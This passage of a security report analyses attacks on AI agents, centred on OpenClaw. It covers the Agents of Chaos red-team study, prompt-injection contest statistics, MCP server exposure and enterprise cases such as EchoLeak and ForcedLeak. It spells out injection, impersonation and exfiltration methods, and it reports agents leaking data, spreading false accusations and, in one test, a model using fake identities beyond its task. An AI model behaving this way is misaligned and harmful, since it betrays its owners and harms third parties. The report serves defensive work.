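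An attacker can target an agent through another agent, either by running one or by hijacking one that the target already deals with. The operator may recognise the other agent's account without knowing who owns it, what instructions it follows or whether an attacker now controls it. Agents can also keep a pointless exchange going much longer than people would. Shapira and colleagues told two OpenClaw agents to respond to each other's messages. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

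### Three attacks that worked

That exchange was one of the tests in *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 attacking six OpenClaw agents. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. All six agents used email and the chat service Discord, had unrestricted shell access and could edit their own instructions. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches.

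This setup broke OpenClaw's rule of one trust boundary per gateway, because people trying to cause harm could message agents that had their owners' authority. The study shows what can happen when an operator relies on the model to tell the owner from everyone else.

The agents often obeyed outsiders. Doug and Mira listed files, transferred data and ran commands for a researcher who did not own them, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. Another researcher claimed to be running out of time and asked Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's mailbox, but when asked for the whole email, it sent the message with the number included.

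In the second attack, a researcher pretended to be Ash's owner, Chris, by changing a Discord display name. This failed in the channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, because Ash detected that the account's user ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as Chris. It deleted the files holding its memory, character and tool settings. The researcher was also able to change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

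Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. A check in the gateway would be more reliable, because conventional software would apply it whatever the message contained. Newer models still need such a check. In Anthropic's tests, a relative weakness of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, was that it accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify.

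The third attack used an outside document. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and stored it as a GitHub Gist, an online text file that the researcher could edit at any time. Ash saved the link in its memory. The researcher then added "holidays" to the document, each with rules for how agents should behave. After a reminder to check the constitution, Ash followed the rules for "Agents' Security Test Day" and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it.

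AIR's experiment with the changing installation page worked in a similar way, but the victim had to install a skill, while this attack needed only a conversation. Ash also shared the link with other agents and explained the document to them, though nobody had told it to. An operator who suspects an attack like this should search the agent's memory for links to pages that other people can edit, because the link stays there after the conversation ends.

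### Attacks that failed

The agents also resisted several attacks. One researcher tried to get an agent to post a fake system update on Moltbook. The update contained instructions in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. Any agent that decoded and followed them would have emailed its identifier to an outside address and spread a false warning about an imminent data wipe. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised the attack and refused to post the update. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image, and it rejected more than 14 variations that used fake administrator tags or role-play.

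In other tests, an agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email. Jarvis, which had leaked its owner's bank details, refused to alter the account number in the stored emails.

Another attack failed, but the agents had weaker grounds for rejecting it. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rejected the story, and a message from the Discord account said that the account was genuine. But an impostor would have given the same answer. The two agents also treated each other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same Discord account.

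### What case studies can show about frequency

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often the attack would work. Shapira and colleagues weren't trying to estimate failure rates and did not record every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their results. Also, the participants were AI researchers invited to look for weaknesses, and they could change tactics whenever something seemed promising.

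The failed attempts are equally weak evidence that an agent is safe. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded by using a new private channel. Chance may matter too. The agents Doug and Mira ran on the same model, but when a researcher asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the request looked like social engineering, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests.

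These cases can help an operator decide which attacks to include in a threat model, but estimating how likely those attacks are requires tests that count every attempt.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two large contests that counted attack attempts. In both, participants attacked anonymised models in simulated settings for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second contest, which OpenClaw's threat model cites.

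| | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March to April 2025 | Results published in March 2026 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Routes | Direct messages and outside content | Outside content only |
| What counted as success | The agent broke its policy | In most scenarios, the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user |

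In the first contest, attacks through outside content succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct messages. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are probably so much higher than the 3.4% success rate across all attempts because they are counted by session.

The second contest gave attackers more information than they would normally have. They could read the conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their measured success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

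The published rates count an attack as successful only if it was also hidden from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, hidden or not, which is nearly twice its published rate. An operator who would be harmed even if the user noticed the attack should use the higher figure.

The two contests used different scenarios, rules and ways of counting, so comparing their results doesn't show whether models became safer from one to the next. In both, more capable models weren't reliably more secure. In the second contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

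The number of successes also overstates how many different attacks people found. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but counted an attack as new if even one word differed. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that told the model it was in a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The same problem can affect a company's own tests. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may contain one attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

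Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform for agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### Success rates in late 2026

Developers' own test results improved during 2026. On the benchmark that Gray Swan built from the first contest, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted April model, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the developer's safety report). The rate was still near zero after 100 attempts. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in coding tests from the same card, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

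Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it covers. But Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the agent tests. Operators need to check both results, because a stranger who is allowed to message the agent can ask directly for something harmful.

In OpenAI's figures, attacks through outside content succeed far more often than attacks in direct messages. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in October GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, so indirect attacks succeeded hundreds of times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Accepting messages only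 from approved people would not stop indirect attacks.

Anthropic and OpenAI use different tests, so these percentages can't be used to rank their models. A very low rate may also mean that the test is too easy. OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models already scored too well on the commonly used tests for the tests to tell them apart. The company trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses that those tests missed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. As a security company, PromptArmor benefits from concern about such attacks, but its results are a reason not to treat a near-zero rate as immunity.

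### Why retries matter

Most attackers can try more than once, often just by sending another email, so their chance of succeeding at least once is higher than the success rate per attempt. In the second contest, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. But participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, or about 320 per scenario on average, and found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count. The number of successes against each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

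The system card that Anthropic published in February 2026 shows the same effect. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had worked was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

An operator can limit how many messages one account may send, but an attacker may open more accounts. An attacker with access to the same model can also test thousands of injections privately and send the target only the one that works best. The operator would then see one suspicious message, or none, instead of thousands of failed attempts.

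Dziemian and colleagues tested how well successful attacks can be reused. When they reran attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models in the contest. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses could therefore develop attacks on a highly resistant one.

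Rehearsing an attack is less useful when the attacker can't reproduce the target agent's setup. An injection that depends on a particular tool may fail if the real agent doesn't have that tool or has it under a different name. Keeping these details private can slow an attacker down, although a public agent may reveal them in conversation.

### Shared feeds and Moltbook

An attacker can also target many agents with a single post on a feed they read, such as Moltbook. The site had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, according to Shapira and colleagues. When it had just over 1.5 million, there were about 17,000 identifiable human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Registrations don't show how many agents were active, but any agent that visited could read text from accounts whose owners were unknown to it.

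Suppose a malicious post reaches 100,000 agents and 0.5% of them follow its instructions. The attacker gains control of 500 agents without choosing a target or knowing who owns them. The 0.5% rate comes from attacks written for a particular conversation, so a general post might succeed much less often. Success could also vary widely between posts, because if most of the agents run on the same model, a post that works on one may work on a large share of them at once. Reid and colleagues expect failures in open environments to appear across whole populations of agents for reasons like this.

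An agent attacked through a feed can also spread the attack by posting to it. The fake system update in *Agents of Chaos* would have spread this way, with each hijacked agent publishing more false warnings, but the first agent refused to post it. Ash shared the constitution without being asked, which shows that an agent can pass on hostile instructions when they look useful.

People can also use agents to spread false claims. After the two-week study, a researcher pretended to be Chris again and gave Ash an invented story that a named person was planning to hurt people. Ash sent the accusation to its whole mailing list and tried to post it on Moltbook, but its account there was temporarily suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, other lab members were asking about the message. It came from an agent they knew, and nothing about the sender's account would have shown them that an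 outsider had dictated it.

### False identities and reputation scores

One way to deal with strangers is to give each agent a reputation score, as online marketplaces do for sellers. This works poorly against Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many accounts under false identities to gain influence.

Suppose a marketplace gives each agent the average of its ratings, from 1 to 5. An honest agent has 40 ratings with an average of 4.6. A competitor registers 60 accounts and has each one give it a 1. The new score is

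(40 × 4.6 + 60 × 1) / 100 = 2.44

The competitor can use the same 60 accounts to give its own agent a perfect 5. In general, if there are *h* honest ratings with an average of *r*, and *s* false ratings of *v*, the score is

(*hr* + *sv*) / (*h* + *s*)

As *s* grows, the score gets closer to *v*, the number the attacker chose. If accounts are free, the attacker also controls *s*. A larger number of honest ratings slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

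Free accounts also let an agent with a record of fraud return under a new name. The marketplace could distrust all newcomers, but honest ones would then struggle to earn their first ratings.

Giving one vote to each owner instead of each agent would stop owners from gaining votes by running more agents, provided that the site can check that the owners are different people. If every account on Moltbook had one vote, the average identifiable owner would have had 88. A marketplace can also charge for each account, which makes 60 false ratings more expensive but may not deter someone who expects to steal more than the fees. An operator can give weight only to ratings from organisations it already knows, though this is little help in judging an agent that none of them has dealt with.

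AI agents can now invent and operate false identities themselves. In a UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), the model tried to submit malicious code to a GitHub project and used fake identities to influence the project's maintainer.

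The target in that case was a person, and nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone. But the same method could work on an agent that treats agreement among several accounts as evidence. An operator should count such accounts as one source unless there is reason to believe different people control them.

Reputation can also be misleading without false accounts. During the study, a researcher emailed Ash a fictional password and asked it to delete the message. Ash later described the episode on Moltbook, and another agent added Ash to a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. An operator who relied on that list would have rejected Ash for a theft it did not commit.

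A verified identity would help show who was responsible for an agent, but not whether its owner still controlled it. If a prompt injection hijacked an agent with a long and honest record, the agent's next message would still come from the same account with the same reputation score.

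## Threats from connected services, stored credentials and exposed machines

An online service can't easily detect that someone has hijacked an agent. It identifies the agent by an access token, which stays valid no matter whose instructions the agent is following.

### How an agent gets and uses access

When an operator connects an agent to a mailbox, the mail provider shows a page listing the requested permissions, such as reading and sending mail. If the operator agrees, the provider issues a token, a long string of characters that the agent can use in place of the operator's password. Most large services follow a standard called OAuth for this. The runtime stores the token and attaches it to each request. The provider checks that the token is valid and covers the requested action, but it can't see the text that led the model to make the request.

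The operator approves the connection once, and the agent may use it for months. Tokens often expire within hours, but the runtime usually has a second token for renewing them. If someone has copied the tokens, turning off the agent doesn't end their access, and the operator has to revoke it with the provider.

An attacker can misuse a token without seeing it by steering the agent that holds it. The requests then come from the usual machine with the usual token, which can delay detection (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An attacker who copies the token can also use it from another computer. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* warns that tokens for Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 could let an intruder move from the agent into other company systems.

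*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes tool calls that make the runtime itself send credentials to an attacker's server during normal operation. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the incomplete settings guard described earlier left a similar vulnerability until OpenClaw version 2026.4.23 replaced the guard's list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones.

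### An agent that carries data between services

Suppose a small software company connects an agent to its support mailbox, private code repository and team chat. The agent reads bug reports, looks up the relevant code and posts a summary in a chat channel that the company shares with outside contractors. Each permission is reasonable for that job.

A fraudster with an account in the shared channel emails a bug report. It ends with a request that whoever investigates should include the project's deployment settings in the summary, so that the contractors can reproduce the fault. The attack then takes three tool calls:

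1. The agent reads the email from the support mailbox.
2. The agent opens the settings file in the repository, which contains a database password.
3. The agent posts its summary, including the password, in the shared channel.

The agent is a confused deputy because it could open the repository and the fraudster could not. The three services accept the agent's requests because each one is permitted and carries a valid token. Only the agent's log connects the email to the chat message.

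An attacker could also start from the shared channel, by posting a message that tells the agent to change the code or search the mailbox for a customer's details. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, advises treating every service connected to OpenClaw as compromised if OpenClaw is. For a company's code repositories, that means assuming an attacker could copy and alter the source code.

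An agent that can read from and write to each of *n* services can carry data from any one of them to any other, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) possible data paths.

| Connected services | Possible data paths | Paths added by the last connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (email) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (and a code repository) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 (and team chat) | 6 | 4 |
| 4 (and a calendar) | 12 | 6 |
| 5 (and file storage) | 20 | 8 |
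| 10 | 90 | 18 |

Restricting which services the agent can write to reduces the number of paths data can take from one service to another. An agent that can read ten services but write to only two of them has 18 paths instead of 90, because each of the two can receive data from the other nine.

The count shows how many combinations a reviewer would have to consider, not how dangerous they are. A path from the payroll system to a shared chat channel matters more than a dozen paths between public calendars. The table also leaves out the web, the agent's memory and the files on its machine, all of which can supply or receive data.

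### Attacks through MCP servers

An MCP server can put hostile text into the model's context before anyone uses its tools. When the agent connects, the server supplies a description of each tool, and the runtime passes these descriptions to the model. A poisoned description contains instructions for the model. For a currency converter, these might be to read the operator's key file before any payment task and include the contents in the request to the converter. The operator may see only the name "currency converter" when approving the connection.

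Hostile text can also arrive in a tool's output, even if the server's owner is honest. An issue tracker that returns a bug report word for word will return any instructions a stranger wrote in it. Checking who runs the server is a reasonable defence against poisoned tool descriptions, but it does little against hostile output.

Someone who takes over a server can change its tool descriptions and output, and read whatever agents send to it. Pinning doesn't help when the server runs on someone else's machine, because the operator doesn't control the code there. The runtime can save the tool descriptions the operator approved and stop if they change, but it can't check output this way because output normally differs between calls.

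Attackers may get in through ordinary programming mistakes. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that between 600 and 1,650 of about 19,000 MCP server code repositories (3.1% to 8.6%) contain exploitable flaws. Many published repositories have few users, so the estimate doesn't show how many agents depend on a vulnerable server.

An MCP server can also be a confused deputy. Many servers store one set of credentials for the database or mailbox behind them and use it for every request. TrendAI's *MCP Security* points out that a server can't apply each user's permissions if it doesn't receive a token from each user. If such a server is on the public internet and requires no login, any caller gets the access the company meant for its own agent.

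### Measurements from live MCP servers

Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that 80% of the cloud environments in its data contain MCP. About one in six of those (about 13% of all the environments) has at least one MCP server reachable from the internet. About 70% of the reachable servers listed all their tools for an anonymous caller, 42% returned real data when the caller used a tool, and 10% exposed a sensitive system.

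Listing tools without a login isn't necessarily a flaw, since a well-built server can still require a login to run them. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*, an earlier scan, checked 119 servers by hand and found that all of them listed their tools. Returning real data may also be harmless, for example if the data is a weather forecast. The 10% figure is therefore the best of the three for judging how often an exposed server could cause serious harm.

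Wiz, a cloud security company, found some of these servers at Fortune 500 companies. One returned a named person's retirement-account balance to a caller who had not logged in. Another exposed an internal issue tracker containing security cases and passwords. Wiz did not try the tools for changing or deleting records, so it doesn't know how many would have worked.

Some servers had a language model with shell access behind them. One of these models refused the request "Show me the AWS credentials", meaning the keys to the company's Amazon cloud account, but returned temporary credentials when the researchers described the same action as a routine check of the server's role. In AgentTrap, too, attacks that resembled maintenance succeeded when obvious ones failed.

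The researchers' tests don't show whether criminals had used the same servers. The companies might not know either, because a hostile call produces no failed login or unusual credential and so may trigger no alert. A lack of reported thefts is therefore only weak evidence that none have occurred.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May, though scanning had begun only on 24 April. In the April data, 1,056 services offered direct access to databases and 687 offered control of a system. About 90 had tools with names such as "run_command". Censys did not run the tools, and some of the services may be decoys. One, "prod-corp-mcp-server", appeared to expose many access keys, but Censys thinks it was probably a trap for attackers or a test.

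Wiz found that nearly all the servers used the original version of MCP, which had no login mechanism. Censys found 89.4% on the March 2025 version, which supports logins but doesn't require them. A server normally uses the version the caller proposes if it supports it, so the difference may partly reflect which version each scanner proposed. With either version, an operator can't rely on the protocol to keep anonymous callers out.

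### One tool shared by many organisations

A law firm, a hospital and a charity with no ties to one another might all use the same hosted MCP server to convert documents. If someone takes over the server and adds an instruction to a tool description, the instruction can reach all three organisations' agents the next time they connect, even though those agents never exchange messages. An agent that copies the instruction into memory will still have it after the server's owner repairs the description.

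Each organisation could reasonably place its agents in Reid and colleagues' singular tier, but that classification would omit the shared server. After an attack, the law firm would see a strange instruction from a supplier it had used for months, with no sign that the hospital had received it too.

In Censys' April data, 5,336 services, or 42.6%, offered exactly the same set of tools as at least one other service, which gives a rough idea of how much sharing there is. Most of the matching services are probably separate copies of the same program. Taking over one copy would not affect the rest, but a malicious update to the program could reach everyone who installed it.

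Shared hosting can link services more directly. Censys found one internet address serving 177 MCP services, apparently by passing requests on to many servers behind it. Someone who controlled the machine at that address might be able to alter the answers from all 177 services. Censys did not measure how many organisations used each service or record any instruction spreading this way.

### Running one's own host

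Operators of OpenClaw also have to protect the machine it runs on. The gateway has a control panel, a web page for chatting with the agent and changing its settings. Strangers who can open the panel may be able to control the agent without a prompt injection.

MITRE describes a researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet. The researcher read credentials for connected services from the agent's configuration file. OpenClaw stored these tokens in plain text, so anyone who could read the file could use them. The researcher then typed requests into the chat window and used the agent's skills to gain root access, meaning full control, inside its container.

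Reports give different reasons why so many panels are reachable. Techzine attributes the problem to a default setting that makes OpenClaw listen on all network connections. But OpenClaw's documentation describes a gateway that accepts only local connections by default, and Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes the same default. Cruz's account of the February version offers a likely explanation. Users had to choose during setup where the gateway should listen, and people who wanted to reach their agent from anywhere chose the open setting.

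OpenClaw then blocked unencrypted outside connections, and Cruz found two common ways around the block. Some people installed a reverse proxy, a program that accepts requests from the internet and passes them to the gateway. This made OpenClaw treat every visitor as local, which could remove the login entirely. Others turned off the device check in the settings. The gateway still required a password or token, but it allowed one as short as the single letter "a".

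Attackers look for these machines. Cruz quotes a team that set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port, the numbered channel through which it receives connections. The first probes arrived within minutes. Some contained prompt injections, but the more sophisticated attackers ignored the model and tried to send commands straight to the gateway, so a model more resistant to prompt injection would not have stopped them.

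Researchers have also found many flaws in the gateway. Of 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 121 to the gateway's connection interface, including 7 critical and 47 high-severity. Only 28 concern plugins and skills. These numbers partly reflect where researchers looked, but they are a good reason not to treat malicious skills as the only serious threat.

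Malware on the machine can steal an agent's files even if the gateway is unreachable from outside. Programs that steal passwords usually search known locations, and OpenClaw keeps its keys, settings and memory in predictable folders. The rankaj skill, described earlier, copied keys this way. Thieves can also use memory files, which may describe the operator's work and contacts in enough detail to make a later fraud convincing.

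VPN Central's *Hacking Groups Target OpenClaw AI Framework in Mass Attacks* reports that criminals compromised more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations and stole access keys. Cruz's company found about as many machines reachable on the default port in the same period, so the reported number of compromises may be unreliable.

### CVE-2026-25253

One flaw made even a local-only gateway vulnerable. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the control panel accepted a gateway address from a web link without checking it. If an operator clicked an attacker's link, the panel connected to the attacker's server and automatically sent it the operator's saved token. The attacker could then use the token to take over the operator's real gateway, much as in the malicious-link attack described earlier.

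Blocking outside connections did not prevent the attack because the operator's own browser made the first connection. The attack only required the operator to open a page, and the agent did not have to read anything.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released in late January. SonicWall describes the initial fix as a prompt to confirm any change of gateway address. This stops the automatic theft, but a user can still approve the wrong address. An operator who may have clicked such a link should both update and replace the token.

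No widespread exploitation had been confirmed when researchers disclosed the flaw in early February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. However, Techzine reports that most OpenClaw instances in a scan that month were still running older versions.

### How many OpenClaw machines are exposed

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw instances range from about 21,000 to more than a million because they measure different things. Censys' January scan looked for control panels with either of two former product names in the page title, so it missed any that already showed the name OpenClaw. Bitsight scanned the default port every day for 13 days and counted every distinct instance it saw, including those that later went offline.

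The security company SecurityScorecard first found 24,034 OpenClaw instances through a title search, and its total rose during the study. *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports an early result, and *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports a later one. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) covers the following months, using a search of Censys' data for instances that had responded within the past day or so. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports Censys' own summer count.

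The larger figures are harder to check. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, by AI Insight Log, reported 250,586 records on a public list called the OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard. A later summary by fanweixiao, *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, reported more than twice as many. TechTarget gives the highest figure but does not name the scan behind it.

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Count | What the figure covers |
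|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control panels with a former name in the title |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | All distinct instances seen over 13 days |
| SecurityScorecard, early result | February | 40,214 | Instances at 28,663 internet addresses |
| SecurityScorecard, later result | By 12 February | More than 135,000 | Instances found by continuous scanning |
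| CyberDesserts, using Censys | 31 March | 63,070 | Instances that had recently responded |
| Censys | July | More than 54,000 | Control panels |
| Exposure Watchboard | Undated | 605,904 | Entries in a public list |
| Unnamed researchers, reported by TechTarget | Undated | More than a million | Not stated |

Counting addresses gives a much smaller number than counting instances of OpenClaw. The security company Penligent notes that SecurityScorecard reported about 42,900 addresses in research dated 9 February, while news reports soon afterwards gave 135,000 instances. A machine may run several instances, and a scanner may record the same one more than once.

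The counts of 135,000 and 63,070 come from different companies, so the difference between them may not reflect a real drop of that size. CyberDesserts attributes it to operators securing or hiding their machines, and some probably did. Censys' counts rose between January and March, although the January search was narrower. Its March and July counts are easier to compare and suggest a decline of about 14%, if Censys used a similar search both times.

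None of these totals measures how many machines an attacker could take over. Most of the panels that Censys found in January still required a token. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of the instances in SecurityScorecard's early result were vulnerable, but scanners usually infer vulnerability from the software version without trying the attack.

The problem extends beyond OpenClaw. In July, Censys found nearly 114,000 reachable copies of n8n, a program that companies use to connect AI agents to other software. About 77,000 were running versions with at least one recently disclosed critical flaw.

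A company can scan its own internet addresses for exposed agents, but CyberDesserts warns that this will miss an agent on an employee's personal cloud account. Such an agent may still hold tokens for the company's email or code repositories. The company may be able to find it by checking which outside applications its employees have authorised to access those services.

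## How closed enterprise systems are attacked

A company that bans OpenClaw and buys a managed agent instead removes three sources of risk. Administrators choose the skills and plugins, so an anonymous publisher can't reach employees just by uploading one. Employees sign in, so each request comes from an identified account. The vendor or the IT department maintains the host, which should prevent the open control panels and outdated versions that scanners keep finding.

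A company with a closed system still wants its agent to read customers' emails, website forms and suppliers' documents. It also gives the agent credentials for records that are worth more than most people's private files. An attacker can therefore send hostile text to the agent, or steal its credentials, without an account at the company. This is possible even under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, where one organisation governs every agent.

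### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. It searches for passages relevant to a question and puts them in the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who knows an employee's address can add to the searchable material by sending an email.

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, used this route in an attack they named EchoLeak. They hid instructions in an email. If Copilot's search later picked up that email, the instructions entered the same context as the company's confidential material and directed the model to send that material out.

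In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) compares EchoLeak with earlier attacks in which the model puts private data in a link's address and the attacker receives the data when the user clicks. EchoLeak did not need a click. An attacker can avoid the click by using an image instead of a link, because software that displays an image usually requests it automatically, and the requested address can contain the data.

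*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, reports that the attack got past two Microsoft defences. The email evaded a classifier designed to detect injected instructions, and the model's output evaded a filter that removes links. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that an attacker could extract any data in Copilot's context.

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Customers have to rely on that statement because Microsoft runs the service. Copilot's search used incoming email as a source of company knowledge. Customers had not counted the inbox as a channel into the system, and may have thought of email only as something their staff read.

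### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce to build agents for sales and customer service. Many also have a Web-to-Lead form on their website, where outsiders such as conference attendees enter their details, which Salesforce saves as a "lead", or possible customer. The security company Noma found that an attacker could write instructions for an agent in the form.

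When Agentforce processed such a lead, the agent carried out the hidden instructions along with the legitimate request (The Hacker News, 2025). It looked up sensitive information about other leads in the customer database and sent it to the attacker's server as part of a request for an image.

Salesforce restricted where the data could go, but its list of trusted addresses included a domain whose registration had expired. Whoever registered the domain next would control a server that Salesforce still trusted. The attack therefore used the public form and the expired domain, two channels that customers had not considered.

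Salesforce secured the domain again and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* also recommends checking existing leads for unusual submissions. This is sensible because the fix would not remove instructions an attacker had already planted in the database.

The fix blocks the route for sending data out, but strangers can still submit text that the model reads. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) reports that in April another security company, Capsule, found injection flaws in Agentforce and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio that attackers could reach through public forms. Both vendors released patches. Noma had recently raised $100 million for an agent security product, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*,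 so it benefits from attention to such flaws. Salesforce's patches nevertheless confirm that the flaw it reported was real.

### The ServiceNow flaw

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle IT requests and other internal work. In October 2025, a researcher at the security company AppOmni reported a flaw that let a stranger impersonate an administrator and give orders to ServiceNow's agents. ServiceNow published its advisory in January 2026. The software accepted the attacker as someone else, so the attack didn't need hidden text to trick the model.

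AppOmni demonstrated it in five steps:

1. The attacker contacts the interface that outside chat apps and agents use to send requests to ServiceNow. The interface requires a secret key, but ServiceNow had shipped the same key to every customer.
2. The attacker supplies an administrator's email address. The software links the conversation to that person's account without asking for a password or a second login check.
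3. The attacker tells an agent that came with the product to create a new user and make that user an administrator.
4. The agent asks for confirmation before each of the two changes. The attacker can't see these requests but waits eight to ten seconds and replies "Please proceed" each time.
5. The attacker resets the new account's password and logs in.

The product required human approval but accepted it from the impostor. An approval step protects a company only if the approval comes through a channel that verifies who is giving it.

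This is one of the few public cases that clearly isolate the effect of adding an agent, because AppOmni also worked out what an attacker could have done with the same two login weaknesses and no agent. The older chatbot followed fixed procedures, so at worst the attacker could have messaged support staff in a colleague's name, without seeing the reply. With an agent that could create records in any table, the attacker could have taken over the whole system.

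Customers could easily have missed this interface. Any active agent could run through it, even one the company had never deployed to a chat channel. A company that listed only the agents its employees used would have left out the one in the demonstration.

AppOmni reports that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the affected applications. It calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it also sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* lists no exploitation. ServiceNow replaced the shared keys and removed the agent. AppOmni warns that customers may have built equally powerful agents of their own, which the fix did not change.

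### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In the Drift case, criminals stole data on a large scale. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, stored the access tokens that connected each customer's chatbot to Salesforce and other services.

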